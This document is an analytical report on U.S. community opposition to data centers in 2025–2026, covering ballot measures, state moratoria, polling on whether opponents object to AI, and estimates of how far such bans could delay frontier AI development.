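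The value of disrupted projects also fell by almost half in the second quarter. But the 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch started tracking in those months, TechSpot reports. That share is probably higher than the share for all new data centers, because an organization that studies opposition is more likely to notice a contested project.

In the third quarter, another tracker, Relae, counted 16 projects that community opposition had stopped, worth an estimated $64 billion in total, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025 (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments stopped 11 by refusing permission or changing zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae's count leaves out delays, so it cannot show whether opposition rose or fell after June.

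### Who linked the towns

A typical opposition group starts with a few neighbors, a social media page and one proposed building. Such groups first united in Virginia, which has long had more data centers than any other state. The Data Center Reform Coalition started there in 2023 and was soon coordinating 41 environmental, conservation and homeowner organizations. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces the national struggle instead to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged xAI over pollution and the lack of public oversight.

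National environmental groups gave these campaigns a shared demand. In December 2025, Food & Water Watch led more than 230 organizations in asking Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed one in a bill. By June 2026, the Stop Data Centers Coalition had more than 500 member groups. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP backed it, according to Rogelberg. Many organizations in such a coalition existed before the data center boom, so its size does not measure how many people became activists because of data centers.

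Some of the money came from climate donors such as the Climate Emergency Fund. In October the fund's head, Philip Eubanks, and the film director Adam McKay urged other funders to support local groups. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*, a summary of their Guardian article, says the fund had put half its money toward such groups. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned $100 billion data center in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund the national opposition, but experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence of this.

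In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio helped campaigns in ten cities and villages to restrict large data centers through their charters, the local equivalent of a constitution. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten succeeded. A village without a lawyer could use a method that had worked elsewhere.

The internet let people far from a project oppose it. Between 2022 and early 2025, Data Center Watch found about 23 petitions with a total of some 31,000 signatures. In the second quarter of 2026, a single petition against a proposed project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000. Most signers probably lived too far away to attend a hearing, so the petition is better evidence of national attention than of local organizing.

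Some places acted because of a project next door. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused development for six months after developers approached neighboring towns, although none had approached Harpersville. Sometimes a rumor was enough to start a campaign. Residents who organize this early are reacting to what they have heard from other places, so their opposition depends less on firsthand experience of noise or higher bills.

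### Maine's veto and New York's order

State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed moratoria, and 14 states had such proposals, according to Data Center Watch.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centers. The bill, LD 307, passed in April 2026 and would have stopped approvals for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, and supporters did not have the votes to override her. A proposal in Oklahoma also failed.

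The veto sent campaigners back to local government. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that communities around the country then turned to ballot measures as another way to control development. Scale shift usually runs from local to state, and this reversal may be temporary, because Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a statewide pause.

New York's legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers by mid-June. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat running for re-election, ordered a one-year halt on new sites of 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium in the country. Project Blue would have been well above the threshold, but a developer could still build a 49-megawatt site. Acting by order let Hochul choose the threshold and end date herself, but she or a successor could lift the halt without a vote.

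Republicans restricted data centers too. By early August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had paused new connections to the state's grid and ordered an audit, according to Data Center Watch. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Hinojosa won in November, as did Keisha Lance Bottoms, who wants a pause in Georgia. Georgia's Democrats also took control of the state's utility regulator for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which power bills were a leading issue.

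These results do not show that data centers decided the elections. Democrats gained seats across the country, and Ruddock, who welcomes the opposition, points out that voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. Before the vote, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently determined the outcome.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

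Local ballot measures give clearer evidence because voters were deciding on data centers alone. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 of them and favored limits in 40, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a count by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Six earlier measures in 2026 had gone the same way. The 41 measures varied widely in what they would do:

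| What voters did | Measures | States |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter consent or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Refused rezoning, a land use or negotiating terms | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |
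| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

Only half of the 40 results were bans or moratoria, so Mahoney overstates the results by writing that voters everywhere except North Dakota either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The number of bans is also uncertain. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three, perhaps because they classified bans with narrow exceptions differently.

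Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, one of the more detailed measures, requires voter approval for any project, data center or not, that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. In Trenton, Ohio, more than 70% of voters supported a data center ban. Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, reports that the ban blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project and leaves the future of another data center, already under construction, in doubt.

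Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, said the city council should not approve the construction of data centers to power AI, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). In Chouteau Township, also in Illinois, 83% voted against future data centers. Both votes were advisory, so officials can ignore them.

More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Opponents tend to collect signatures where they expect to win, so the 41 places are a poor guide to the rest of the country. But in Wilmington, Ohio, city leaders themselves asked voters to rezone four pieces of land for data centers, and roughly 80% rejected each request, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Those votes count as four of the 40 results, although they came from one city.

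The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected new rules for large developments by 325 votes to 105. The rules would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written reasons before the city approved a project. They would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the mayor's argument that a city of Harwood's size could not afford the reviews and that the rules would also have applied to other businesses. The vote therefore shows less support for data centers than that headline suggests. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that supporters of the measure put much of the blame for its defeat on a campaign against it.

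Ohio's campaigners now want to amend the state constitution to ban data centers of 25 megawatts or more. Several Ohio cities adopted nearly the same threshold in November, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on it on 15 December, which suggests that campaigns are copying one another's texts. Getting the Ohio amendment on the ballot has become harder because the number of signatures required depends on turnout in the last election for governor, and turnout in November set a record (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

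### What the laws restrict, and why

Officials who adopt a moratorium usually say they need time to write permanent rules. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months to develop land-use and environmental standards. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply and set a much longer moratorium, through 2031. Neither county was responding to a particular project.

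Other measures set conditions but still allow data centers. Perry, Ohio, will require developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. Janesville, Wisconsin, will hold a vote before allowing any development that costs more than $450 million on a former General Motors site.

In its first survey, Data Center Watch found that Republican officials have more often objected to tax breaks and strain on the grid, and Democratic officials to environmental damage. Both can vote for a size limit for their own reasons. Of the ballot questions described here, only Joliet's mentioned AI, and it was not legally binding.

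The limits can be very strict. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium on data centers. The proposal originally covered those of at least 25,000 square feet, but in November the town's board lowered the threshold to 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

### Zeewolde and Ireland

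In the Netherlands, a fight over one site helped bring about national limits within months. Meta wanted to build a data center on 166 hectares (about 410 acres) of farmland in Zeewolde, a municipality of some 23,000 people, and the council approved the plan in December 2021. Opponents objected to losing the land and to one company using so much renewable electricity. In February 2022, the Dutch government announced a nine-month halt to new data centers covering more than ten hectares and drawing at least 70 megawatts. A local party that opposed the project won Zeewolde's election in March, and Meta dropped the project in July. The government later made the limits permanent but exempted two areas in the north that already had such data centers.

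Ireland's pause came from EirGrid, which operates the national electricity grid. Most Irish data centers are around Dublin, and EirGrid feared that the grid there could not supply many more. In early 2022 it in effect stopped accepting new ones in the area, and it expected the pause to last until 2028. By 2024, data centers used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections on condition that developers provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

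Irish environmental groups had also campaigned against data centers, but the pause depended on a shortage of grid capacity, which developers could get around by supplying their own power. Dutch opponents had objected to the use of land and renewable energy, and a private power plant would not have addressed those objections. New York's order is temporary, like the Irish pause, and will expire in July 2027 unless the state extends or replaces it. Ohio's charter bans are closer to the Dutch limits because they stay in force until voters or a court remove them.

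### Preemption, money and jobs

President Donald Trump has defended the data center industry (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). But local authorities make most permitting decisions, so the White House has little control over local delays. A federal law could override, or preempt, state or local rules. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump sought a law to preempt many state AI rules, but he told officials not to include state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

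States can override towns because towns get their powers from the state. In 2025 West Virginia passed a law that stops counties and cities from applying their own zoning and noise rules to certain large data centers. Such laws could leave local votes without effect, but they could also give scattered groups a reason to unite, as happened at the Seabrook nuclear plant.

Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on elections from South Carolina to Arizona. An affiliate was especially active in Ohio. Ruddock concludes that the fund and its allies gained little from the spending. Her judgment fits the ballot results in Ohio, where data centers lost all 21 votes, though some of the money went to candidates and may still buy influence after the election.

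Data centers give construction workers immediate work, and some union members have spoken in favor of the projects at hearings, as in Marana. But most of that work ends when the building opens, as the job estimates for Project Blue showed, while neighbors live beside the site for decades.

Developers have also begun to sue over decisions they lose, and have won some cases, TechRadar reports. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher, told Rogelberg that more of these disputes may end up in court. Opponents who have to defend a ban there will need lawyers and money more than high turnout at local meetings.

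## Whether data center opponents are objecting to AI

Voters who restricted data centers in November 2026 did not have to explain why. Commentators disagree about whether they were objecting to AI or to water use and power bills, and there is polling evidence for both views. If the objection was to AI, pause campaigners may have millions of potential recruits. A careful developer could satisfy many of the voters whose concern was water or power bills, and carry on building.

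### How opinion turned

In an August 2025 poll for the climate news outlet Heatmap, 43% of voters said they would support a data center near them and 42% said they would oppose one, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. By May 2026, 71% were opposed. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition reached 75% that August, with more than six in ten voters strongly opposed.

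Other pollsters have worded the question differently. Gallup asked about data centers for AI in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, as did the University of Virginia's National Security Institute in its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Respondents could answer "neither" in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a Public First poll, and Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* covers a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies.

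| Poll | Date | Oppose a local data center | Support one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | 42% | 43% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% | 21% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | 34% | 38% |
| UVA | June 2026 | 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% |
| Public First | August 2026 | 46% | 26% |
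| Heatmap | August 2026 | 75% | Not given |

The size of the opposition depends heavily on the question, but both pollsters that asked more than once recorded a steep rise. Milltown's result is an outlier, but even there 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers, so some people who would not oppose one near home still wanted a temporary halt.

### Two explanations

Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI himself, thinks opponents mean what they say. In his account, years of news coverage convinced people that data centers use alarming amounts of water and power, and then developers began proposing them in many more towns. Some of the coverage was accurate. But a widely repeated 267% rise in electricity prices was in the wholesale price at one point on the New York grid, near a nuclear plant that had closed, not in household bills. Masley admits that this explanation suits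 him and that he could be wrong.

The rival explanation is that people dislike AI, large technology companies, big money and new construction, and use whatever local objection is available. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch holds a version of this view. He told Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, that people now object to data centers even without one nearby, because "what they oppose is AI" and they see stopping data centers as the way to stop it.

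People often make both kinds of complaint at the same meeting. Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, adopted a moratorium in June 2026 after a company proposed a 5-megawatt data center, much smaller than those New York's order covers. Most of the about 20 speakers raised concerns such as noise and electricity, according to Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash*, but one objected that "these data centers are for AI".

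Comparisons with dirtier or more dangerous buildings seem to favor the rival explanation. In Gallup's March survey, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Voters in Heatmap's August poll would have preferred even a coal plant to a data center. A coal plant does more harm to its neighbors' lungs, so actual physical harm cannot explain the ranking. Exaggerated beliefs about harm could explain it, and Masley blames those beliefs.

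Masley also doubts that opponents want to punish technology companies. Someone with a grudge against Amazon could fight its warehouses, yet 44% of Americans in Public First's poll would support a warehouse in their community and 23% would oppose it. In the polling he cites, 8% strongly disapprove of Amazon and 5% strongly disapprove of Google. This is good evidence against a grudge toward particular companies, but weaker evidence about objections to AI, because few people associate warehouses with AI.

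### The reasons people give

In April 2026, Gallup asked data center opponents to explain in their own words why they were opposed. Its summary omits some of the figures on AI. Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* includes these, and Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) gives several of the other figures.

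| Reason | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of water, energy, land and other resources | 50% |
| Quality of life, including traffic and property values | 22% |
| Utility bills and the cost of living | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI, such as misuse, ethics and privacy | 13% |
| Jobs, or AI replacing workers | 12% |

These shares add up to 147%, so many people gave more than one reason. Among opponents, 14% expressed a negative view of AI and 13% named a specific concern about it, but Masley could not find in Gallup's results how many did both. He therefore puts the share who mentioned AI between 14%, if everyone in the second group was also in the first, and 27%, if nobody was in both. He concludes that AI is not the main reason for the opposition.

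Even 27% may be too low, because some people in the jobs category meant that AI would replace workers. If none of them also appeared in the other two categories, the share could be as high as 39%. Others in the jobs category may have meant only that a data center would employ few people.

Fox News asked voters in July for their main reason for opposing data centers, and Masley reads the answers as mostly about the buildings' immediate effects. He acknowledges that asking only for the main reason misses people whose second reason is AI.

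The Virginia researchers used both approaches in one survey of more than 3,200 adults. When opponents answered in their own words, they most often used "water", "resources" and "environment". The researchers also asked how far each of five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced people's judgment. Close to 80% of opponents took all five into account. Most opponents will therefore agree that AI matters to them if a pollster suggests it, while a minority bring it up themselves.

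People who accept the local reasons at face value disagree about which one matters most. Mike Greenfield, whose firm conducts Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs". Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard tested that idea in a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people. Concerns about a community's quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support for data centers, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

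### Living near a data center

Milltown's finding that only 8% of opponents live near a data center is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts only people who said they knew of one near their home. Many others may live near one without realizing it, since Pew Research Center estimates that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center. Bove reports that 8% of all Americans know of one nearby. If both 8% figures are right, opponents are no more likely than Americans overall to know of one.

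Pew compared people who live near data centers with people who don't and found little difference in their opinions. Matt Levendusky of Annenberg told WHYY (*Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026) that people near proposed sites also differ little from others, and concluded that the opposition isn't NIMBYism.

These comparisons suggest that firsthand experience of noise or construction is not the main cause of opposition, but they aren't evidence that AI is. In Milltown's poll, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centers.

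### Changing the building or its purpose

Researchers can avoid relying on people's stated reasons by varying what they ask people to judge. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers conclude that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but treated a data center proposal as a chance to judge the whole AI industry. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that opposition was associated with distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government.

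Randomization makes the comparison between buildings reliable, but the researchers could not randomize people's distrust of technology companies. Distrustful people may also be quicker to believe that a data center will drain the local water supply, in which case their objection would still be about water. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, stated the conclusion cautiously in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026): "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

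Public First asked about building more data centers in America for different purposes. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favor and 24% against, while for training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against. The nine-point rise in opposition roughly measures how many people object to the AI rather than the building, and is about a quarter of those who opposed AI data centers. Masley suggests that some people may be reacting to size, because the largest new data centers are mostly for AI.

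Another poll, by Echelon Insights, asked whether learning that a data center would be used for AI would make people more or less likely to support it. Davis, in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, reports that Republican support fell from 49% to 24% with this information, which would be a much larger effect. But the 24% are apparently those who answered "more likely", so the figure would leave out Republicans who still supported the data center and didn't care what it was for.

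### Opposition rose while views of AI stayed the same

Annenberg's two surveys are some of the best evidence for Masley's view because mostly the same people took both. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. Growing hostility to AI is therefore very unlikely to have caused the rise in opposition to data centers.

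Heavy AI users opposed local data centers almost as much as non-users did, even though they were much less likely to expect AI to harm the country. Among people who used AI many times or almost every day, 60% opposed local data centers and 29% expected AI to harm the country. Among those who never used it, the figures were 64% and 54%. People who already disliked AI may have turned against data centers once these were in the news, but that alone would not explain why heavy users were almost as opposed.

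Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), however, reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They also tend to be more pessimistic about other kinds of development, but the gap is much wider for data centers. Disliking AI therefore seems to increase opposition without being necessary for it.

### What happens when developers address the complaint

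If Masley is right, opposition should fall when a developer pays for its own power and uses little water, as long as people believe that it will. The rival explanation predicts that opponents would doubt the developer's promise or find another objection, so opposition would barely change. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when people doubt the promise, because someone whose only concern really is the water supply will also keep opposing the project if they think the company is lying.

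Opposition to data centers kept rising as technology companies made promises about electricity and water. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* describes Microsoft's pledge early in 2026 to pay more for the electricity its data centers use. Large technology companies then signed a White House "ratepayer protection pledge" to secure their own power, and by June Nvidia, Amazon and Google had announced ways to reduce water use. Jon Green, a county supervisor in Iowa, told Heatmap he did not know whether a responsible data center could be built at a cost developers would accept.

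Promises do not necessarily lower bills, so this is weaker evidence against Masley's account than it looks. The Washington Examiner reports that electricity prices rose by 6.1% in the year to April 2026. Public First found that between January and July, Americans became more likely to see data centers as a drain on resources. Anyone who believed the problem was getting worse had reason to become more opposed to data centers, whatever they thought of AI.

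Experiments that give people reassuring facts should test this more cleanly. The Rainey Center, a think tank, told voters that many data centers fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. Afterward, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% said less supportive. The center reported the difference as a net shift of 31 points. Masley first cited the result as a 31-point jump in support, then retracted the point after a reader explained the mistake.

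Voters can feel more favorable toward data centers without changing sides. Suppose 30 voters in 100 support data centers, and 37 feel more favorable after hearing about the recycled water. Of those 37, 20 were already supporters, 14 go from strong to mild opposition, and three switch from opposition to support. Support then rises only from 30% to 33%. The real change could have been larger or smaller, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

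Money appears to change more minds, at least in hypothetical questions. In a poll by David Shor, support for a local AI data center rose from 31% to 59% if it came with a 10% cut in property taxes. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, objects that Shor seems to have made up the 10%. The Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would get them to support one. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% would require more than $1 million. Most of these people do not seem to object to AI on principle, although a resident could accept the money and still dislike AI.

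*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, reports that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if it came with safety guardrails. The guardrails would not reduce a data center's water use, so about a third of the opposition seems to have concerned AI or the lack of rules for it. But "guardrails" is an appealing word, and some voters may have imagined limits on noise and power use.

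### How many opponents a campaign about AI could recruit

Between 14% and 27% of data center opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned AI without prompting. Since 71% of adults opposed a local data center, that is roughly 10–19% of all adults. This estimate combines two Gallup surveys taken a month apart. Even the lower figure would be more than 25 million people, compared with about 1,000 at PauseAI's largest rally.

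In the Annenberg survey in the summer, 61% of adults opposed local data centers and 39% expected AI's impact on the country to be negative. Even if everyone who expected a negative impact also opposed local data centers, more than a third of the opponents did not expect one. A movement against AI would have to persuade these people about AI as well as recruit them.

Regulation would be an easier cause for them to join. In the same survey, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Because 61% and 68% add up to 129%, at least 29% of adults, or nearly half of data center opponents, must have held both views. The AI Policy Institute's result also suggests that rules would satisfy many of the opponents who do care about AI.

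None of these figures measures how many opponents support a frontier pause, and disliking AI is not a reliable sign of supporting one. At a Philadelphia protest against data centers in August, two people who did not live near a proposed site told WHYY they were worried about surveillance. A privacy law could satisfy them even if companies kept training more capable models.

Masley thinks politicians might persuade opponents that the fight was always about something else, though he doesn't believe it is now. Pause campaigners could try this too, and they would have a large audience. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 40% of adults said they would consider signing a petition against a data center in their community. But 59% would think about energy or water prices when deciding whether to support one, so a campaigner who started with the dangers of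 AI would often be changing the subject.

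## Whether data center moratoria slow frontier AI

Neighbors who object only to noise or power bills could still slow frontier AI, because companies need more computing power to train more capable models. Pause campaigners would then benefit even if the neighbors never supported a pause. So far the effect looks small. American communities had passed more than 300 local moratoria by October 2026, but the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed each affected project and found that only three were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. A national ban, which two members of Congress have proposed, could have a much larger effect.

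### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced their bill on 25 March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, and it had not become law by December.

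The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is stricter than most local moratoria. It would ban starting construction of an AI data center, finishing one already under construction, or upgrading an existing one. The bill does not define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes the server racks, so a court might treat installing newer chips as an upgrade. That would matter a great deal for frontier AI, because companies add computing power by replacing chips as well as by constructing buildings.

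The ban would cover any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* correctly objects that ordinary cloud data centers have these features too, so the bill does not single out frontier AI. A campus like Project Blue would probably have had to stop along with one that trains frontier models.

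The moratorium has no end date. Congress would have to end it expressly, after passing laws to ensure that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, so that these do not threaten working families' health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs and go ahead only where the affected communities approve.

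The laws that Sanders wants would require approval before release, but a company could still train a more capable model and use it internally, including to speed up its own AI research. The laws would therefore fall short of a pause on frontier AI development. The ban on building data centers would constrain AI companies while it lasted, but it would end once those laws were in place.

The bill discusses catastrophic risk in its findings, which explain why Congress is acting. They cite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. The binding part reflects this concern only in the condition that mentions the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez's office summarizes that condition as protecting "long-term economic and social stability", although she also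 spoke of the "existential harm" that AI poses.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. Sanders argued that Congress could not let a few billionaires decide the future of the economy and democracy. Asterisk notes that one of his statements began with the environment and electricity costs, moved on to jobs and left AI safety until last, and concludes that the bill is really about opposition to local construction. The order of topics is weak evidence of that, because the bill's findings begin with warnings about AI and mention electricity only once, in connection with a Meta site in Louisiana. Asterisk has stronger evidence in Denver's moratorium, which Sanders cited as vindication even though the city acted because of land use and electricity.

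Few other proposals link power bills, jobs and extinction so closely. But two national politicians wrote this one, so it is weak evidence that people fighting local data centers have come to want a pause.

### Turning lost computing power into days

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban on new data centers in a single state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. He assumes that developers would build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. The blogger Masley, who cites the estimate, calls this assumption unrealistic, so the true delay would be even shorter.

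A simple calculation gives a more generous upper limit. Suppose the computing capacity available for AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and a ban removes 5% of it with no replacement. Without the ban, capacity after *t* years would be 2.5^*t* times today's level. With the ban it is 0.95 × 2.5^*t*. The industry then reaches any given level of capacity *d* years late, where:

0.95 × 2.5^*d* = 1

*d* = ln(1/0.95) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.056 years, or about 20 days

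Capacity that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by about a quarter of a percent a day, so it takes roughly 20 days to make up the missing 5%. At that rate, a delay of 5 to 10 hours would mean that a ban removed only 0.05–0.1% of capacity. Narayanan may have had a smaller share in mind, or may have allowed for progress that does not depend on more computing power.

In SemiAnalysis's audit, the three late projects total about 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. If capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's additions make up 60% of the total at the end of it, so losing 6% of the additions would remove about 3.6% of the total. Under the formula, that would mean a delay of about 15 days. This estimate counts a gigawatt in an old data center as equal to one in a new data center, leaves out a freeze in Texas that the audit did not count, and assumes that companies do nothing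 about the missing capacity.

### How companies get around a ban

Developers can build elsewhere. If they replaced four-fifths of the blocked capacity on time, a ban that would have removed 5% of capacity would remove only 1%, and the delay would fall from 20 days to four. Masley points out that training sites mostly need power and empty land, and that counties often compete for a data center that another has rejected.

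Both critics and supporters of moratoria say that blocking data centers in one place can move them elsewhere. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, which is skeptical of moratoria, predicts that "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will". The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected people who breathe the same air. The AI Now Institute treats this as a reason for a national moratorium, since a local moratorium can send a project to the nearest place with weaker rules.

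Many moratoria do not force a developer to move. According to Tom's Hardware, they tend not to affect a project's site, permits or timeline. For example, a county may act after a project has its permits, or lift its moratorium before the developer is ready to build. New York's order exempts projects whose applications for certain state permits were already complete (Randolph 2026, *Why New York State imposed a data center moratorium*).

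Moving a planned data center elsewhere still delays it, and delay is expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data center one year sooner. A local dispute that delays a developer by a year therefore hurts it even if it eventually builds the same number of servers.

A company that ends up with less computing power than it planned can also choose what to cut. Suppose it expected 100 units, 40 for training and 60 for inference, and a ban leaves it with 95. It could keep all 40 for training and cut inference by five, either by raising prices or by limiting how much each customer can use. Masley expects roughly this, and he thinks it is a bad trade for safety because the public would have less experience of what AI can do while the models kept improving. But paying customers help fund the next training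 run, so a shortage that lasted for years would probably reduce training too.

Masley estimates that frontier training takes place on perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from large numbers of angry neighbors, though he names Memphis as an exception. He knows of no local ban that has blocked one of these campuses, but he accepts that such a ban would matter more than other bans.

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction and suggests that the shortage holding companies back could move from buildings to chips. If companies had more finished buildings than chips to put in them, blocking one building would only send its chips to another and cause almost no delay. All three authors work at SemiAnalysis, which sells detailed data on these sites. Other forecasters are less confident about the pace of construction, and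 one investor mentioned in the paper expects about half as much capacity to open in 2027 as the paper forecasts.

### Limiting buildings and limiting training

Anthropic's decision to slow down is a useful comparison because it affected training directly. On 30 November 2026, the company's chief executive announced a delay to its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks but continued its other research. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

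The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, based on its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The estimated delay is much shorter than six weeks partly because researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods while the large training run is on hold.

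Shrinking the 20 days from the worked example in the same proportion would be wrong, because a general loss of capacity would affect experiments as well as large training runs, and at every company. But Anthropic's case shows that even a direct limit on training may achieve little if research the limit doesn't cover continues.

The same forecasters expect more from a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a newly developed model for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal minimum of 60–90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day period.

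| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-year data center ban in one state | 5–10 hours | Narayanan, via Masley |
| Ban that removes 5% of computing capacity | At most about 20 days | Worked example |
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
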